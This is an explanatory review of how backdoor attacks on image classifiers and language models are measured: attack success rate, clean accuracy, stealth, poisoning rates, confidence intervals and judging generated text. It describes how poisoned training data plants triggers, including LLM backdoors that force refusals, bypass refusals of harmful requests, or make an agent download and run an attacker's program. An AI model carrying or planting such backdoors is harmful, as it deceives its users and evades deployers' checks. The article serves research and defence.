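# How backdoor attacks on neural networks are scored: success, stealth and side effects

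## What a backdoor attack is and what its scores must show

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it behaves normally until an input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger, and then does what the attacker wants. This hidden behaviour is the backdoor. An attacker can plant one by altering some of the training data, controlling the training, or editing the finished model. All three routes exist because few organisations build a model entirely by themselves. They rent computing, download models that others have trained, and collect data from sources they cannot vouch for. Researchers have studied backdoor attacks on neural networks since 2017, first on image classifiers and later on language models, and they compare the attacks using a few scores.

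### How a few altered images plant a backdoor

Much of the evidence comes from one small dataset, CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs in ten classes such as bird, dog and truck. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences in *SoK* and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, an even simpler set of handwritten digits.

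A neural network for this task takes the pixel values of an image and returns ten probabilities, one for each class. It predicts the class with the highest probability. Every training image has a label, and a loss function measures how far the network's output is from that label. For each small batch of images, the training program computes the loss and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce it. The developer then measures accuracy on the test images, which were not used in training.

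Now suppose that an attacker can touch part of the training data. The trigger is a white square, three pixels by three, in the bottom right corner, and the target label (the class that the attacker wants triggered images to receive) is "bird". The attacker picks 150 training images of other things, pastes the square onto each and changes the labels to "bird". The training program itself stays as it was, but it now minimises

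Σ L(F(x), y) + Σ L(F(T(x)), bird)

where F is the network, L the loss, x an image, y its label and T the operation of pasting the square. The left-hand sum runs over the 49,850 untouched images and the right-hand sum over the 150 poisoned samples. A dog with the label "bird" produces a large loss for as long as the network goes by the dog, and large losses push hardest on the weights. The square is what the 150 images have in common, and almost no other image has it. A network that learns to read the square as "bird" can therefore bring the right-hand sum close to zero and leave the left-hand sum nearly untouched.

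Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, ran an attack of this kind on CIFAR-10 by poisoning 150 images, or 0.3% of the training set. Their network, a standard design called ResNet18, classified 94.7% of ordinary test images correctly, the same as when it was trained without poisoned data. It gave the target label to 100% of the triggered images.

Backdoor attacks on text models work in much the same way. In *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) give the example of placing the meaningless token "cf" in front of a film review as a trigger. When a model writes text instead of choosing a class, the attacker has a target behaviour rather than a target label.

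### BadNets and Blended

Two attacks from 2017 recur throughout the literature, and Abad and colleagues found them to be the ones that defence papers test most often.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who sends a network design to an outside trainer, tests the returned model on private validation images, and accepts it if its accuracy is high enough. The backdoored model has to pass that test and still let the attacker control its output on inputs that contain the trigger. In the paper's street-sign experiment, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network.

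In that scenario the attacker runs the whole training. Later evaluations mostly use the name "BadNets" more narrowly, for an attack that pastes a patch onto training images and changes their labels, while the victim does the training. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, classifies BadNets as pure data poisoning. The meaning has changed further in work on language models, where Zhou and colleagues credit the original BadNets paper with rare-word triggers such as "cf", although its experiments were on images. A row marked "BadNets" in a table of text attacks may well refer to an inserted word.

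Blended spreads the trigger over the whole picture. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a pattern k into an image x by the rule

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

where the blend ratio α runs from 0 (the untouched image) to 1 (the pattern alone). Their victim was a face-recognition network with about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people, and their patterns were a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise. Wu and colleagues class BadNets as visible and local and Blended as invisible and global. "Invisible" holds only for some patterns and ratios, however: at α = 0.2 the cartoon showed through like a watermark, while the noise was still hard to notice.

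BadNets is an easier test of a defence than Blended. In Wu and colleagues' results, most defences easily defeated BadNets, but Blended withstood most of them on all four datasets.

### Dirty labels and clean labels

In their usual form, both attacks are dirty-label attacks, meaning that the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned samples. This leaves evidence in the data, such as an image of a dog with a white square that is labeled "bird".

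In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested how easily mislabelled poisoned images can be found. They trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean and used it to score a CIFAR-10 training set in which 100 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. Mislabelled images should produce a high loss, so they inspected the images with the highest loss. The top 300 or so included about 20 poisoned images, whereas a random draw of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. This crude screening misses most of the poisoned images, but a person who sees 20 mislabelled images with the same mark in the corner will know that something is wrong.

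A clean-label attack leaves every label correct. In the running example, the attacker could mark only pictures of real birds. Turner and colleagues tried this simple version with 1,250 marked images, a quarter of the target class, and it passed 50% success for only one of the ten classes. The network can learn to recognise the bird without relying on the mark, so a clean-label attack has to make the image's own content harder to learn from while keeping the label believable. With such changes, Turner and colleagues got above 50% success on half of the classes using 75 poisoned images. The dirty-label attack was already very effective with about the same number. Keeping the labels correct therefore makes an attack somewhat less reliable, and comparing the success rates of the two kinds without mentioning the labels is unfair to the clean-label attack.

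The distinction between dirty-label and clean-label attacks also determines which defences might work. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), label checks and clustering can expose dirty-label samples because their images and labels don't match, while clean-label samples are far harder to find. Abad and colleagues consider clean-label attacks the more realistic threat, but report that the vast majority of defences have been tested only against dirty-label attacks.

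### Several aims, several measures

Chen and colleagues listed what their attacker wanted: success on triggered inputs, no loss of performance on other inputs, few injected samples, and a pattern people would overlook. They also checked that a wrong pattern, such as a different pair of glasses, did not activate the backdoor. Later work added programs that search for backdoors or try to remove them. Each of the attacker's aims has its own measure.

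| What the attacker wants | Measure | What a good value leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger works | Attack success rate (ASR): share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants | Whether the model is of any use without the trigger |
| Normal behaviour stays the same | Clean accuracy, next to that of a clean control model (same training, no poisoned samples) | Whether there is a backdoor at all |
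| Nothing else sets the backdoor off | False trigger rate, and near-trigger accuracy for similar but wrong triggers | Whether the true trigger works |
| A few samples are enough | Poisoning rate (a share) and poison count (a number) | Whether each sample looks odd |
| People notice nothing | Image-difference measures and human inspection | Whether a program would notice |
| Programs notice nothing, and the backdoor survives | Detection rates, and ASR after a removal defence | How the attack fares against other methods |

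ASR and clean accuracy must be reported side by side rather than averaged. A broken model that labels every CIFAR-10 image "bird" has an ASR of 100% if "bird" is the target class, and a clean accuracy of 10%. A normally trained model has a clean accuracy of about 94% and an ASR near zero. Averaging the two scores gives the broken model 55% and the normal one about 47%, though neither contains a backdoor.

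The aims also conflict. Using the Hello Kitty pattern at a training ratio of 0.02 and a test ratio of 0.2, Chen and colleagues raised the number of poisoned samples from 115 to 1,154. ASR rose from 83.00% to 99.92%, while clean accuracy fell from 97.26% to 95.59%. The clean control model scored 97.83%. Which of the two attacks is better depends on how closely anyone examines the data and how large a loss of accuracy would raise suspicion. A formula could rank them only after assigning weights to these two risks of detection.

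An attack can score well on stealth because it failed to implant a working backdoor. Adap-Patch is a patch attack designed to keep poisoned samples from standing out in the network's internal representation of the data. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Tajalli and colleagues measured an ASR of 92.2% on CIFAR-10 but only 2.98% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. If a detector finds nothing in the CIFAR-100 model, that is little evidence of stealth, because the model barely has a backdoor to detect.

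### Three things that can be stealthy

Papers on backdoor attacks use the word "stealth" loosely. In a single paper, Chen and colleagues used it for injecting few samples, for a pattern that people overlook, and for a model whose test accuracy has not dropped. A claim of stealth is clearer when it states what is supposed to go unnoticed and by whom.

The poisoned data has to get past whoever collects or cleans the training set, which depends partly on its labels and on how many samples were altered. The triggered input has to get past any person or system monitoring the model in use, such as a guard beside a face scanner or a filter in front of a classifier, though sometimes there is no monitoring. The model has to get past the people who test it before deployment, who may examine its internals as well as its accuracy.

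An attacker can use a fainter trigger in the training data than in the test inputs. Chen and colleagues poisoned 115 training samples with random noise at a blend ratio of 0.2, which people hardly notice. The attack success rate (ASR) was 53.74% when the test images had noise at the same ratio, and over 97% when the ratio in the test images was 0.5. A summary that pairs the 97% with the hardly noticeable noise would misreport the result, because the test images behind that figure were altered much more heavily. Turner and colleagues saw the same effect. Wherever a faint trigger reached more than 20% ASR, the full-strength version raised it to nearly 100%.

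A backdoor can also be stealthy in the model itself, and unchanged test accuracy is the least demanding form of this stealth. Gu and colleagues examined one of their street-sign networks and found groups of neurons in a late layer that fired only when the trigger was present. Tajalli and colleagues measured the traces that ten attacks left in the model's features, meaning how the network represents triggered and ordinary images, and in its parameters, meaning whether a few components carry the backdoor. No family of attacks was stealthy in the input, features and parameters at once. Patch and overlay attacks changed the input only slightly or moderately but left large traces in both features and parameters. Clean-label attacks tended to change the image heavily but leave small traces in the parameters.

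Calling an attack "stealthy" is useful to a reader only if the claim specifies whether the attack is stealthy in the input, the features or the parameters. Even specialists can disagree about a single attack. Abad and colleagues cite Grond, a clean-label attack, as stealthy in all three. Less than a year later, Tajalli and colleagues, a team that shares several members with theirs, confirmed the small traces in the parameters but rated the clean-label family, including Grond, high for changes to the input. The later result deserves more weight because it rests on a broad set of measurements under one protocol.

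### Who reads the scores

Researchers who propose an attack want to show a high ASR with no loss of clean accuracy, using little poisoned data and making little visible change to it. Readers need to know the trigger strength, the labels and the number of samples as much as the result.

Defences are judged on the same two main scores as attacks, but a good defence lowers ASR while keeping clean accuracy high. Robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that still receive their correct original label, is also worth reporting, because a defended model that no longer labels the marked dog a bird may now label it a truck. Even the two main scores often go unreported. In the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, about 65% of defences at AI conferences were reported with an ASR and about 48% with a clean accuracy; at security conferences the shares were about 80% and 39%. Only 9 of the 183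 papers reported how stealthy the attacks in their tests were, so a reader often cannot tell whether a defence beat a well-hidden backdoor or an obvious one.

People who must decide whether to trust a model cannot compute the ASR, because that means putting the trigger on test inputs, and only the attacker knows the trigger. They can measure clean accuracy, but attackers design backdoors to leave it almost unchanged. In the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the clean network's. These readers need papers to report how often a detector catches a backdoor whose trigger the defender does not know, how often it flags a clean model, what a removal defence does to a model that had no backdoor, and how long these defences take to run. Abad and colleagues found that defence papers rarely give running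 times, and that most do not discuss what the defence does to a clean model.

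## Attack success rate and clean accuracy

A backdoored model has to meet two conditions. Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, a paper on backdoors in text classifiers, wrote them in essentially this form:

F(x) = y  and  F(T(x)) = t

F is the model, T adds the trigger to an input x whose correct label is y, and t is the target label. Clean accuracy is how often F(x) = y, and the attack success rate (ASR) is how often F(T(x)) = t.

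### The two formulas

Clean accuracy = (test inputs with F(x) = y) ÷ (all test inputs)

ASR = (test inputs with y ≠ t and F(T(x)) = t) ÷ (test inputs with y ≠ t)

*Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) gives the ASR in this form, and Turner and colleagues wrote the same quantity as a conditional probability. On CIFAR-10, with "bird" as the target label, the tester pastes the white square onto the 9,000 test images that don't show a bird and counts how many the model classifies as "bird". If the count is 8,730, the ASR is 97%.

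If the model labels a triggered image of a dog as a cat, and cat is not the target class, the attack has failed. The model's error shows up only in robust accuracy. When the model writes free text, someone must first decide whether an answer matches the target behaviour. The criterion for success can also vary for classifiers. In their face-recognition experiments, Chen and colleagues accepted a prediction only if its probability was above 0.85 and treated anything lower as "not sure", which is a stricter test than taking the most probable class.

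Both scores are needed because a model can meet either condition without the other. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compares two ways of poisoning a set of handwritten digits. One gives randomly chosen images random wrong labels, and the other plants a backdoor with a white square as the trigger. With 20% of the training set poisoned, the random labels lowered the clean accuracy of a simple classifier (logistic regression) by 7.05 percentage points. The backdoor lowered it by 0.25 points and had an ASR of 98.84%. A buyer who looked only at clean accuracy would have rejected the model trained on random labels and accepted the backdoored one. ASR alone would miss a loss of clean accuracy, as with the broken model that calls everything a bird.

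### Which inputs belong in the denominator

The formula leaves out images of the target class because a model should label birds "bird" even without an attack. Suppose that a clean model has an accuracy of 94%, that its errors fall evenly across the classes, and that the white square has no effect on it. It will mislabel about 60 of the 9,000 other images as "bird", so its ASR is 0.7%. Including the 1,000 bird images would add 940 correct answers and raise the ASR to 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%. A model that made no errors would have an ASR of 0% without the target class and 10% with it, or 50% with it on a task with two equally common classes.

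In general, let q be the target class's share of the test set, and suppose that the model still labels triggered images of that class correctly. Then

ASR over all inputs = q + (1 − q) × ASR without the target class

| ASR without the target class | Over all inputs, CIFAR-10 | Over all inputs, two equal classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 90% | 91% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

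The choice matters a great deal for attacks that barely work and for defences that succeed, but hardly at all for strong attacks. On the two-class task, a defence that completely erased the backdoor would still appear to leave the attacker with a 50% success rate.

Papers do not always state whether their ASR counts inputs that already belong to the target class. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) defines ASR as the probability that the model predicts the target class once an image carries the trigger, without restricting the images. Chen and colleagues excluded inputs of the target class when they tested wrong triggers, but not in their definition of ASR. Excluding them there would have made almost no difference, because the model had to tell 1,283 people apart.

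Results sometimes hint at whether target-class images were counted. Shen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, report how often clean models gave the target label to triggered images. For one network, the rates were exactly 10.00% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 1.00% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Those are the rates to expect if the trigger had no effect and target-class images were counted.

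Success rates are harder to interpret in *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (Sun and Dai, 2025). Sun and Dai attacked networks that classify graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds, on five tasks with two classes each. They divide by "all attacking samples" but do not specify whether these include graphs of the target class. An older attack that they used for comparison scored 19.64% on the dataset where 20% of the graphs have the target label, and between 42% and 58% on the other four, where that share is between 45% and 50%. A completely ineffective attack would score roughly the same if the target class was included. But the clean models on those four datasets are only 65% to 74% accurate, so even if the target class was excluded, their ordinary errors could give an ineffective attack a score of something like 25% to 35%.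 Readers therefore cannot tell whether the older attack worked a little or not at all. Sun and Dai's own attack scored above 99% in the same comparison, and including or excluding the target class would make little difference to that score.

### One target or many

So far the attacker has wanted every triggered input to receive the same label. Most research studies this one-target setting, often under the name "all-to-one". In the many-target setting, the label that the attacker wants depends on the input's true class. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, describe this with a function G that assigns a target to each class. A common choice for K classes is

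G(y) = (y + 1) mod K

so that a triggered image of class 0 should come out as class 1, class 1 as class 2, and the last class as class 0. The trigger is the same white square throughout. An attack succeeds on an input when F(T(x)) = G(y). Since no class is its own target under this rule, there is nothing to leave out of the denominator, and a perfect model that ignored the trigger would score 0% over the whole test set.

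The many-target task is also harder to learn. With one target, the network can output "bird" whenever it detects the square, whatever else is in the picture. With many targets, it has to classify the original object correctly and then shift the label, so if it misclassifies a dog as a cat, it also outputs the wrong target. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training set poisoned, Wang and colleagues measured an ASR of 97.4% with one target, 89.2% with two and 86.7% with ten. With 0.2% poisoned, ASR fell to 87.8% with one target and 43.8% with ten. An ASR of 87% can therefore be mediocre for one target but good for ten.

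Some attacks target a single source class, for example by making the model label only ships as trucks. This narrows the denominator further, because their ASR covers only ships that carry the trigger.

Even when an attack has only one target class, the choice of class can affect the scores. *Reflection Backdoor* (2020) repeated an attack on a dataset of German traffic signs with five different target classes. ASR ranged from 87.98% to 91.81% and clean accuracy from 81.29% to 86.30%. Some of that spread may come from the training runs rather than the targets, but a paper that tests one target reports only one result from such a range.

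### The drop in clean accuracy

A clean accuracy of 89% could be excellent or alarming, depending on what the same network would have achieved without the attack. The usual remedy is to subtract:

Clean-accuracy drop = clean accuracy of the clean control model − clean accuracy of the backdoored model

Drops in clean accuracy are often so small that chance explains them, and some are negative. In one of Khan and Abusaqer's tests, the backdoored model was 0.05 percentage points more accurate than the clean one, a difference of one image in a test set of 2,000. Sun and Dai found several negative drops, the largest of 1.15 points, and attributed the ones they discussed to randomness in training. They also wrote that the effect strengthens the attack's stealth, but this does not follow, because another training run could reverse a difference that arose by chance.

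Larger drops sometimes get too little attention. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, planted backdoors by editing the weights of a trained network, and described the loss of clean accuracy as minimal on all their datasets. That is fair for most of the vision transformers they tested. But on ResNet18, the other architecture, accuracy fell from 94% to 89% in one CIFAR-10 experiment and from 93% to 84% in one on images of human tissue. A hospital that knew how accurate its model should be would probably notice a nine-point drop.

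Some researchers treat clean accuracy as a measure of utility, and others treat it as a measure of stealth. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) uses it as a sign of how much of its original utility the model keeps in normal use. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020) likewise lists performance on ordinary inputs as "model utility". Gupta and colleagues call clean accuracy a measure of stealth at the level of the model, and Sun and Dai consider an attack stealthier when the drop in clean accuracy is smaller. Both interpretations make sense, because a model that performs badly is less useful and also gives its user a reason to become suspicious.

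Utility and stealth can differ when the user has nothing to compare the model with. A network with 89% accuracy instead of 94% is less useful, but a buyer who has never seen the better version may accept it without question. Researchers need the clean control model to judge utility, but its accuracy is only a guess at what the buyer expects, which they need to know to judge stealth. For both purposes, an average over all inputs can hide serious harm to a single class.

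### When the trigger also misleads a clean model

A high ASR shows that triggered inputs receive the target label, but not that the poisoned data caused this. When the trigger is a small white square, it is reasonably safe to infer that poisoning is the cause, because the square has little effect on a clean model. Other triggers change far more of the input. Some attacks on text use a program to rewrite each sentence in a trigger style, such as that of the Bible, or with an unusual grammatical structure that serves as the trigger. A clean model can also misclassify these rewritten sentences.

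Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, tested how often this happens. For each attack they trained one model on clean data and another on partly poisoned data, and then gave both the same triggered test sentences. They proposed to score attacks by the difference, which they named the attack success rate difference (ASRD):

ASRD = | ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of the clean control model |

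The table below gives some of their results for BERT, a language model they trained further as a classifier. The inserted word serves the same purpose as the white square, and the last column is in percentage points.

| Trigger | Task | ASR, clean control model | ASR, poisoned model | ASRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible style | Hate speech | 89.55% | 90.67% | 1.12 |
| Bible style | Film reviews | 79.98% | 94.70% | 14.72 |
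| Bible style | News topics | 83.27% | 97.64% | 14.37 |
| Sentence structure | Film reviews | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| Sentence structure | Offensive language | 3.76% | 99.19% | 95.43 |
| Sentence structure | News topics | 6.02% | 94.09% | 88.07 |
| Inserted word | Film reviews | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |

All three kinds of trigger look very effective when only the poisoned model is tested, but they differ widely when it is compared with a clean model. On the hate-speech task, poisoning added so little to the effect of the Bible style that Shen and colleagues left the dataset out of their tests of defences. The structural trigger depends much more on poisoning. Shen and colleagues call an attack significantly overestimated when the clean model's ASR is more than a quarter of the poisoned model's. With BERT, the structural trigger exceeds that threshold only on film reviews, and only slightly.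 Their broader claim that most of the power of these attacks has nothing to do with a backdoor fits the style attack but not the structural one.

They found two reasons why a clean model gives the target label so often. First, rewriting can produce sentences unlike anything in the training data. They classed 21.1% of the film reviews rewritten as poetry this way, using a measure of how improbable a text is. Second, rewriting can change what a sentence means. In one of their examples, the rewritten review calls a film lame twice. The target label was "negative", so a model that answers "negative" is right, but the answer still counts as a success for the attack.

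The figures for the style attack are hard to reconcile with later evidence. Gupta and colleagues also used the Bible style as a trigger for BERT on film reviews, poisoned 1% of the data without changing labels, and counted only reviews outside the target class. Their poisoned model gave the target label to 17.0% of the rewritten reviews. A clean model should do so about as often or less, but Shen and colleagues report 79.98% for their clean model. Their definition of ASR does not exclude the target class, and including it would explain part of the gap. However, with two equal classes, the clean model would still have to mislabel about 60% of the remaining reviews. A clean baseline is still necessary, but the claim that style alone fools a clean model four times out of five should be replicated before it is accepted.

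Image triggers can have the same problem. Shen, He and colleagues studied networks that first learn from unlabelled images by filling in hidden parts. When they placed a single patch at random on some of those images, ASR on CIFAR-10 was 53.04%, only slightly above the clean model's 50.21%. With nine patches per image, ASR rose to 98.89%, against a clean baseline of 57.04%.

Eggen and colleagues computed their trigger by optimisation and also tested it on the clean model. The trigger for making the model classify cars as trucks worked on 91% of images with the clean vision transformer and 95% with the backdoored one, so it is mostly an adversarial example, an input altered to mislead an ordinary model. The trigger for making the model mistake one type of blood cell for another worked on no images with the clean model and 89% with the backdoored one, so that attack depends on the edited weights.

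Shen and colleagues' formula takes the absolute value of the difference in ASR between the poisoned model and the clean control model, so an attack that makes the target label less likely gets a positive score. In one of the experiments on masked images, a patch had an ASR of 0.00% on the poisoned model and 57.61% on the clean one. The formula would give this failed attack an ASRD of 57.61 points. Simply subtracting the clean model's ASR from the poisoned model's, without taking the absolute value, fixes the flaw and gives −57.61 points.

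### Whether the cause matters to the attacker

Suppose two attackers, Anna and Ben, want negative film reviews to pass as positive, and each tests 1,000 of them. Anna rewrites her reviews in the style of a sermon. The poisoned model classifies 930 of them as positive, and the clean control model classifies 620 as positive. Ben inserts a rare word into his reviews. The poisoned model classifies 900 of them as positive, and the clean model 30.

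| | ASR, poisoned model | ASR, clean control model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (style) | 93% | 62% | 31 points |
| Ben (rare word) | 90% | 3% | 87 points |

Although Anna has the higher ASR, Ben has by far the stronger backdoor. If Anna only wants her reviews to get through, she may not care why the model misclassifies them, and the 93% is what matters to her. This is a fair objection to replacing ASR with the difference, and Shen and colleagues partly accept it. They would allow an attack that works on clean models to be judged on plain ASR, provided that its inventors present it as an adversarial attack and compare it with the best adversarial attacks. They object to comparing a mixture of the two methods with pure backdoors and crediting the whole result to the backdoor.

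The cause matters to the defender. Suppose the website discovers the poisoned data and retrains its model without it. Ben's success rate falls to 3%, but Anna's falls only to 62%, because cleaning the training data doesn't stop a sentence that fools a clean model. Rewriting alone accounted for most of Anna's success rate, so poisoning the data may not have been worth the risk.

The difference can also make a backdoor look weaker than it is. Anna's backdoor could add at most 38 points, because the style had already flipped 62% of the reviews. Assuming the poisoned model also misreads those 620 reviews, the backdoor flipped 310 of the other 380, or 82%. For Ben, the share is 870 of 970, or 90%, so the two networks learned their triggers about equally well.

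The same calculation makes some published results look different. In Shen and colleagues' tests with the Bible style on film reviews, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, went from 80.03% to 97.79%. That increase is only 17.76 points, but it is 89% of the room left. With song lyrics as the style on hate speech, BERT went from 90.75% to 90.93%, or 2% of the room left. It is impossible to tell from the poisoned networks' ASRs alone that the first had learned its trigger and the second had not. Readers can calculate whichever figure they need if a paper prints both success rates rather than only the difference.

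### How much of a score is chance

Every ASR comes from a limited number of test inputs, and a different sample would have given a slightly different result. Suppose that an attack succeeds on 230 of 256 triggered inputs, or 89.8%. For a success rate p measured on n inputs, the simplest 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which here gives 89.8% plus or minus 3.7 points. The formula breaks down near 100%. If all 256 inputs succeed, it returns an interval of zero width, as though the next failure were impossible. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, avoids this:

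(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Successes | ASR | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 of 256 | 50.0% | 43.9% to 56.1% |
| 230 of 256 | 89.8% | 85.5% to 93.0% |
| 256 of 256 | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |
| 8,100 of 9,000 | 90.0% | 89.4% to 90.6% |

With 256 inputs, a reported ASR of 90% is compatible with a true rate of 86% or 93%, so a ranking of attacks two or three points apart is unreliable. If a tester draws separate inputs for two models, the difference between their rates has a wider confidence interval than either rate. Testing both models on the same inputs usually narrows that interval, because inputs on which they agree don't affect the difference.

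These intervals describe one trained model. Training also involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are set at random from a number called the seed. The same attack can succeed to different degrees with different seeds. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) gives results for 25 classifiers that all carry the same type of backdoor. Their clean accuracy was 91.3% with a spread of 0.3 points, and their ASR was 97.8% with a spread of 3.5 points. The ASR varied more than ten times as much as the clean accuracy, so a single training run gives a less reliable estimate of the ASR.

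Some attacks are far less stable than that. Eggen and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten seeds. In one of their tests on tissue images, the ASR was 85% plus or minus 10 points for the backdoored model and 53% plus or minus 30 points for the clean one. In the test with cars and trucks, the clean model's interval runs from 85% to 97% and the backdoored model's from 91% to 99%. These two intervals overlap so much that, on their own, they don't show whether the backdoor contributed anything.

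The meaning of "±" also differs between papers. Eggen and colleagues use it for a 95% confidence interval of the mean, while Wang and colleagues use it for the standard deviation of five trials. Wang and colleagues' 89.2 ± 1.5 for two targets corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9 points either way. If Eggen and colleagues calculated their interval in the usual way, their ± 10 points for the tissue images implies a standard deviation of about 14 points between single runs.

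Results also vary with which training examples the attacker poisons, and Wang and colleagues cite three papers on selecting more effective ones. The choice probably matters most when few examples are poisoned, as when Shen, He and colleagues reached an ASR of 89.37% with 50 poisoned images. A researcher who draws one set of images and retrains with ten seeds measures the variation from training but not from the choice of images. Khan and Abusaqer used one fixed seed for everything, so their success rates of 96.67% to 100% come from a single draw for each condition.

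Testing all of this means drawing a new set of poisoned samples for each seed, training a poisoned model and a clean control model, and giving both the same triggered inputs. This requires two training runs per seed, which take little compute for a CIFAR-10 model but a lot for a large language model.

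## Deciding whether generated text counts as a success

To score an attack on a classifier, the tester checks whether the predicted label matches the attacker's target label. With a language model, many different texts can show the same target behaviour. If the attacker wants the model to refuse ordinary requests, for example, "I cannot help with that" and "Sorry, I'm unable to do this" are both successes. The tester therefore needs a success test, a rule for deciding whether an output counts as a success. Two testers with different rules can report different ASRs for the same outputs.

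### Matching strings and keywords

The simplest rule is to search the output for one exact string. This takes almost no computation and always gives the same result for the same output. It suits targets where the harm depends on the exact wording. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are language models that issue commands to a computer. Their backdoor makes an agent download and run a program from the attacker's web address. If the agent gets the address wrong, the attack fails, so a nearly correct address should not count as a success.

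The search pattern requires the essential parts of the command, allows any options between them, and does not count an output that only mentions the address. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked a sample of the matching outputs and judged that 98.5% would work as written for one type of trigger and 93.7% for the other. Because the sample contained only matches, this check can find outputs wrongly counted as successes, but not successes that the pattern missed.

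Exact matching works badly when the attacker cares only about the meaning. It misses every paraphrase, and it counts an output as a success even if the output quotes the target string in order to reject it.

Keyword matching is a looser test. If the backdoor is meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, a tester can list typical refusal phrases and count every output without one as a success. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) define success in this setting as any non-refusal. Nonsense and harmless answers that change the subject then count as successes. A keyword list can also miss real successes, because a model may apologise and then comply.

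Some models often fail to refuse harmful requests even without a trigger. Of the four models that Makhlouf and colleagues attacked, GPT-2 had the highest ASR, at 95.2%, and TinyLlama the lowest, at 85.7%. Clean accuracy, which here means the share of harmful requests that the model refuses when the trigger is absent, was 78.9% for GPT-2 and 98.7% for TinyLlama. Without the trigger, then, GPT-2 failed to refuse 21.1% of these requests and TinyLlama 1.3%. The trigger raised the non-refusal rate by 74.1 percentage points for GPT-2 and 84.4 for TinyLlama, so TinyLlama ranks above GPT-2 on this measure.

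Another experiment in the same paper shows how badly a pattern can overcount. Makhlouf and colleagues tried to extract email addresses that models had memorised from their training data. One model produced an average of 1,632 different strings per run that looked like email addresses, but only 27 of them matched the real addresses the researchers could check against.

### One backdoor scored in two ways

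A 2026 replication by a single researcher measured how much exact matching can distort a result. It retested two published techniques for removing backdoors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, chat models with about seven billion parameters each. The phrase "Current year: 2024" was meant to trigger a fixed refusal, "I am sorry. I cannot help with that", whatever the user had asked. The original evaluation counted an output as a success only if it contained this wording.

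The researcher used 256 triggered prompts that the models had not seen in training. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted the answers into four categories:

- Good: appropriate and accurate.
- Strange: appropriate, but with irrelevant material or small typing errors.
- Wrong: false, beside the question, or in breach of an instruction.
- Refused: an explicit refusal or an invented excuse.

To check the judge, the researcher labelled 280 answers by hand and agreed with it on 256 of them, or 91.4%. After reading the judge's reasoning on the other 24, the researcher decided that the judge was wrong on 13 and the hand label was wrong on 11. By that count, the judge was 95.4% accurate and the researcher 96.1%. Both figures are probably a little high, because they assume that the two were right wherever they agreed, and because the researcher settled the disagreements after reading reasoning only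 from the judge.

The first removal technique switches off some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. With 32 heads off, the exact-match ASR on Llama fell from 99.6% to 65.2%, but the judge still classified about 99% of the answers as refusals. In 58 of the 256 answers, the model wrote some variant of "We are sorry" that the exact match didn't recognise.

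The second technique subtracts a "backdoor vector", a pattern of internal activity associated with the backdoor, at one layer of the network. At layer 20 of Llama, it brought the exact-match ASR below 5%, an apparent removal of 95%. But 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that.", which exact match didn't count as a success even though little more than the words "I am" was missing from the backdoor's target response.

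### The behavioural attack success rate

The replication proposes a score based on how many good answers come back. Llama's expected share of good answers was 65.63%, or 168 of 256. A perfect removal should restore that share, not 100%. Suppose that the trigger spoils a share s of all answers, regardless of how good they would have been. Then

good answers after removal = (1 − s) × good answers expected

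and solving for s gives the behavioural attack success rate:

s = 1 − (good answers after removal ÷ good answers expected)

After the removal, Llama gave good answers to 78 of 256 triggered prompts, or 30.47%. The rate therefore fell from 100%, when no triggered prompt got a good answer, to 1 − 30.47/65.63, or 53.6%. The technique thus removed about 46% of the effect on Llama, rather than the apparent 95%, and 28% on Qwen, rather than the apparent 75%.

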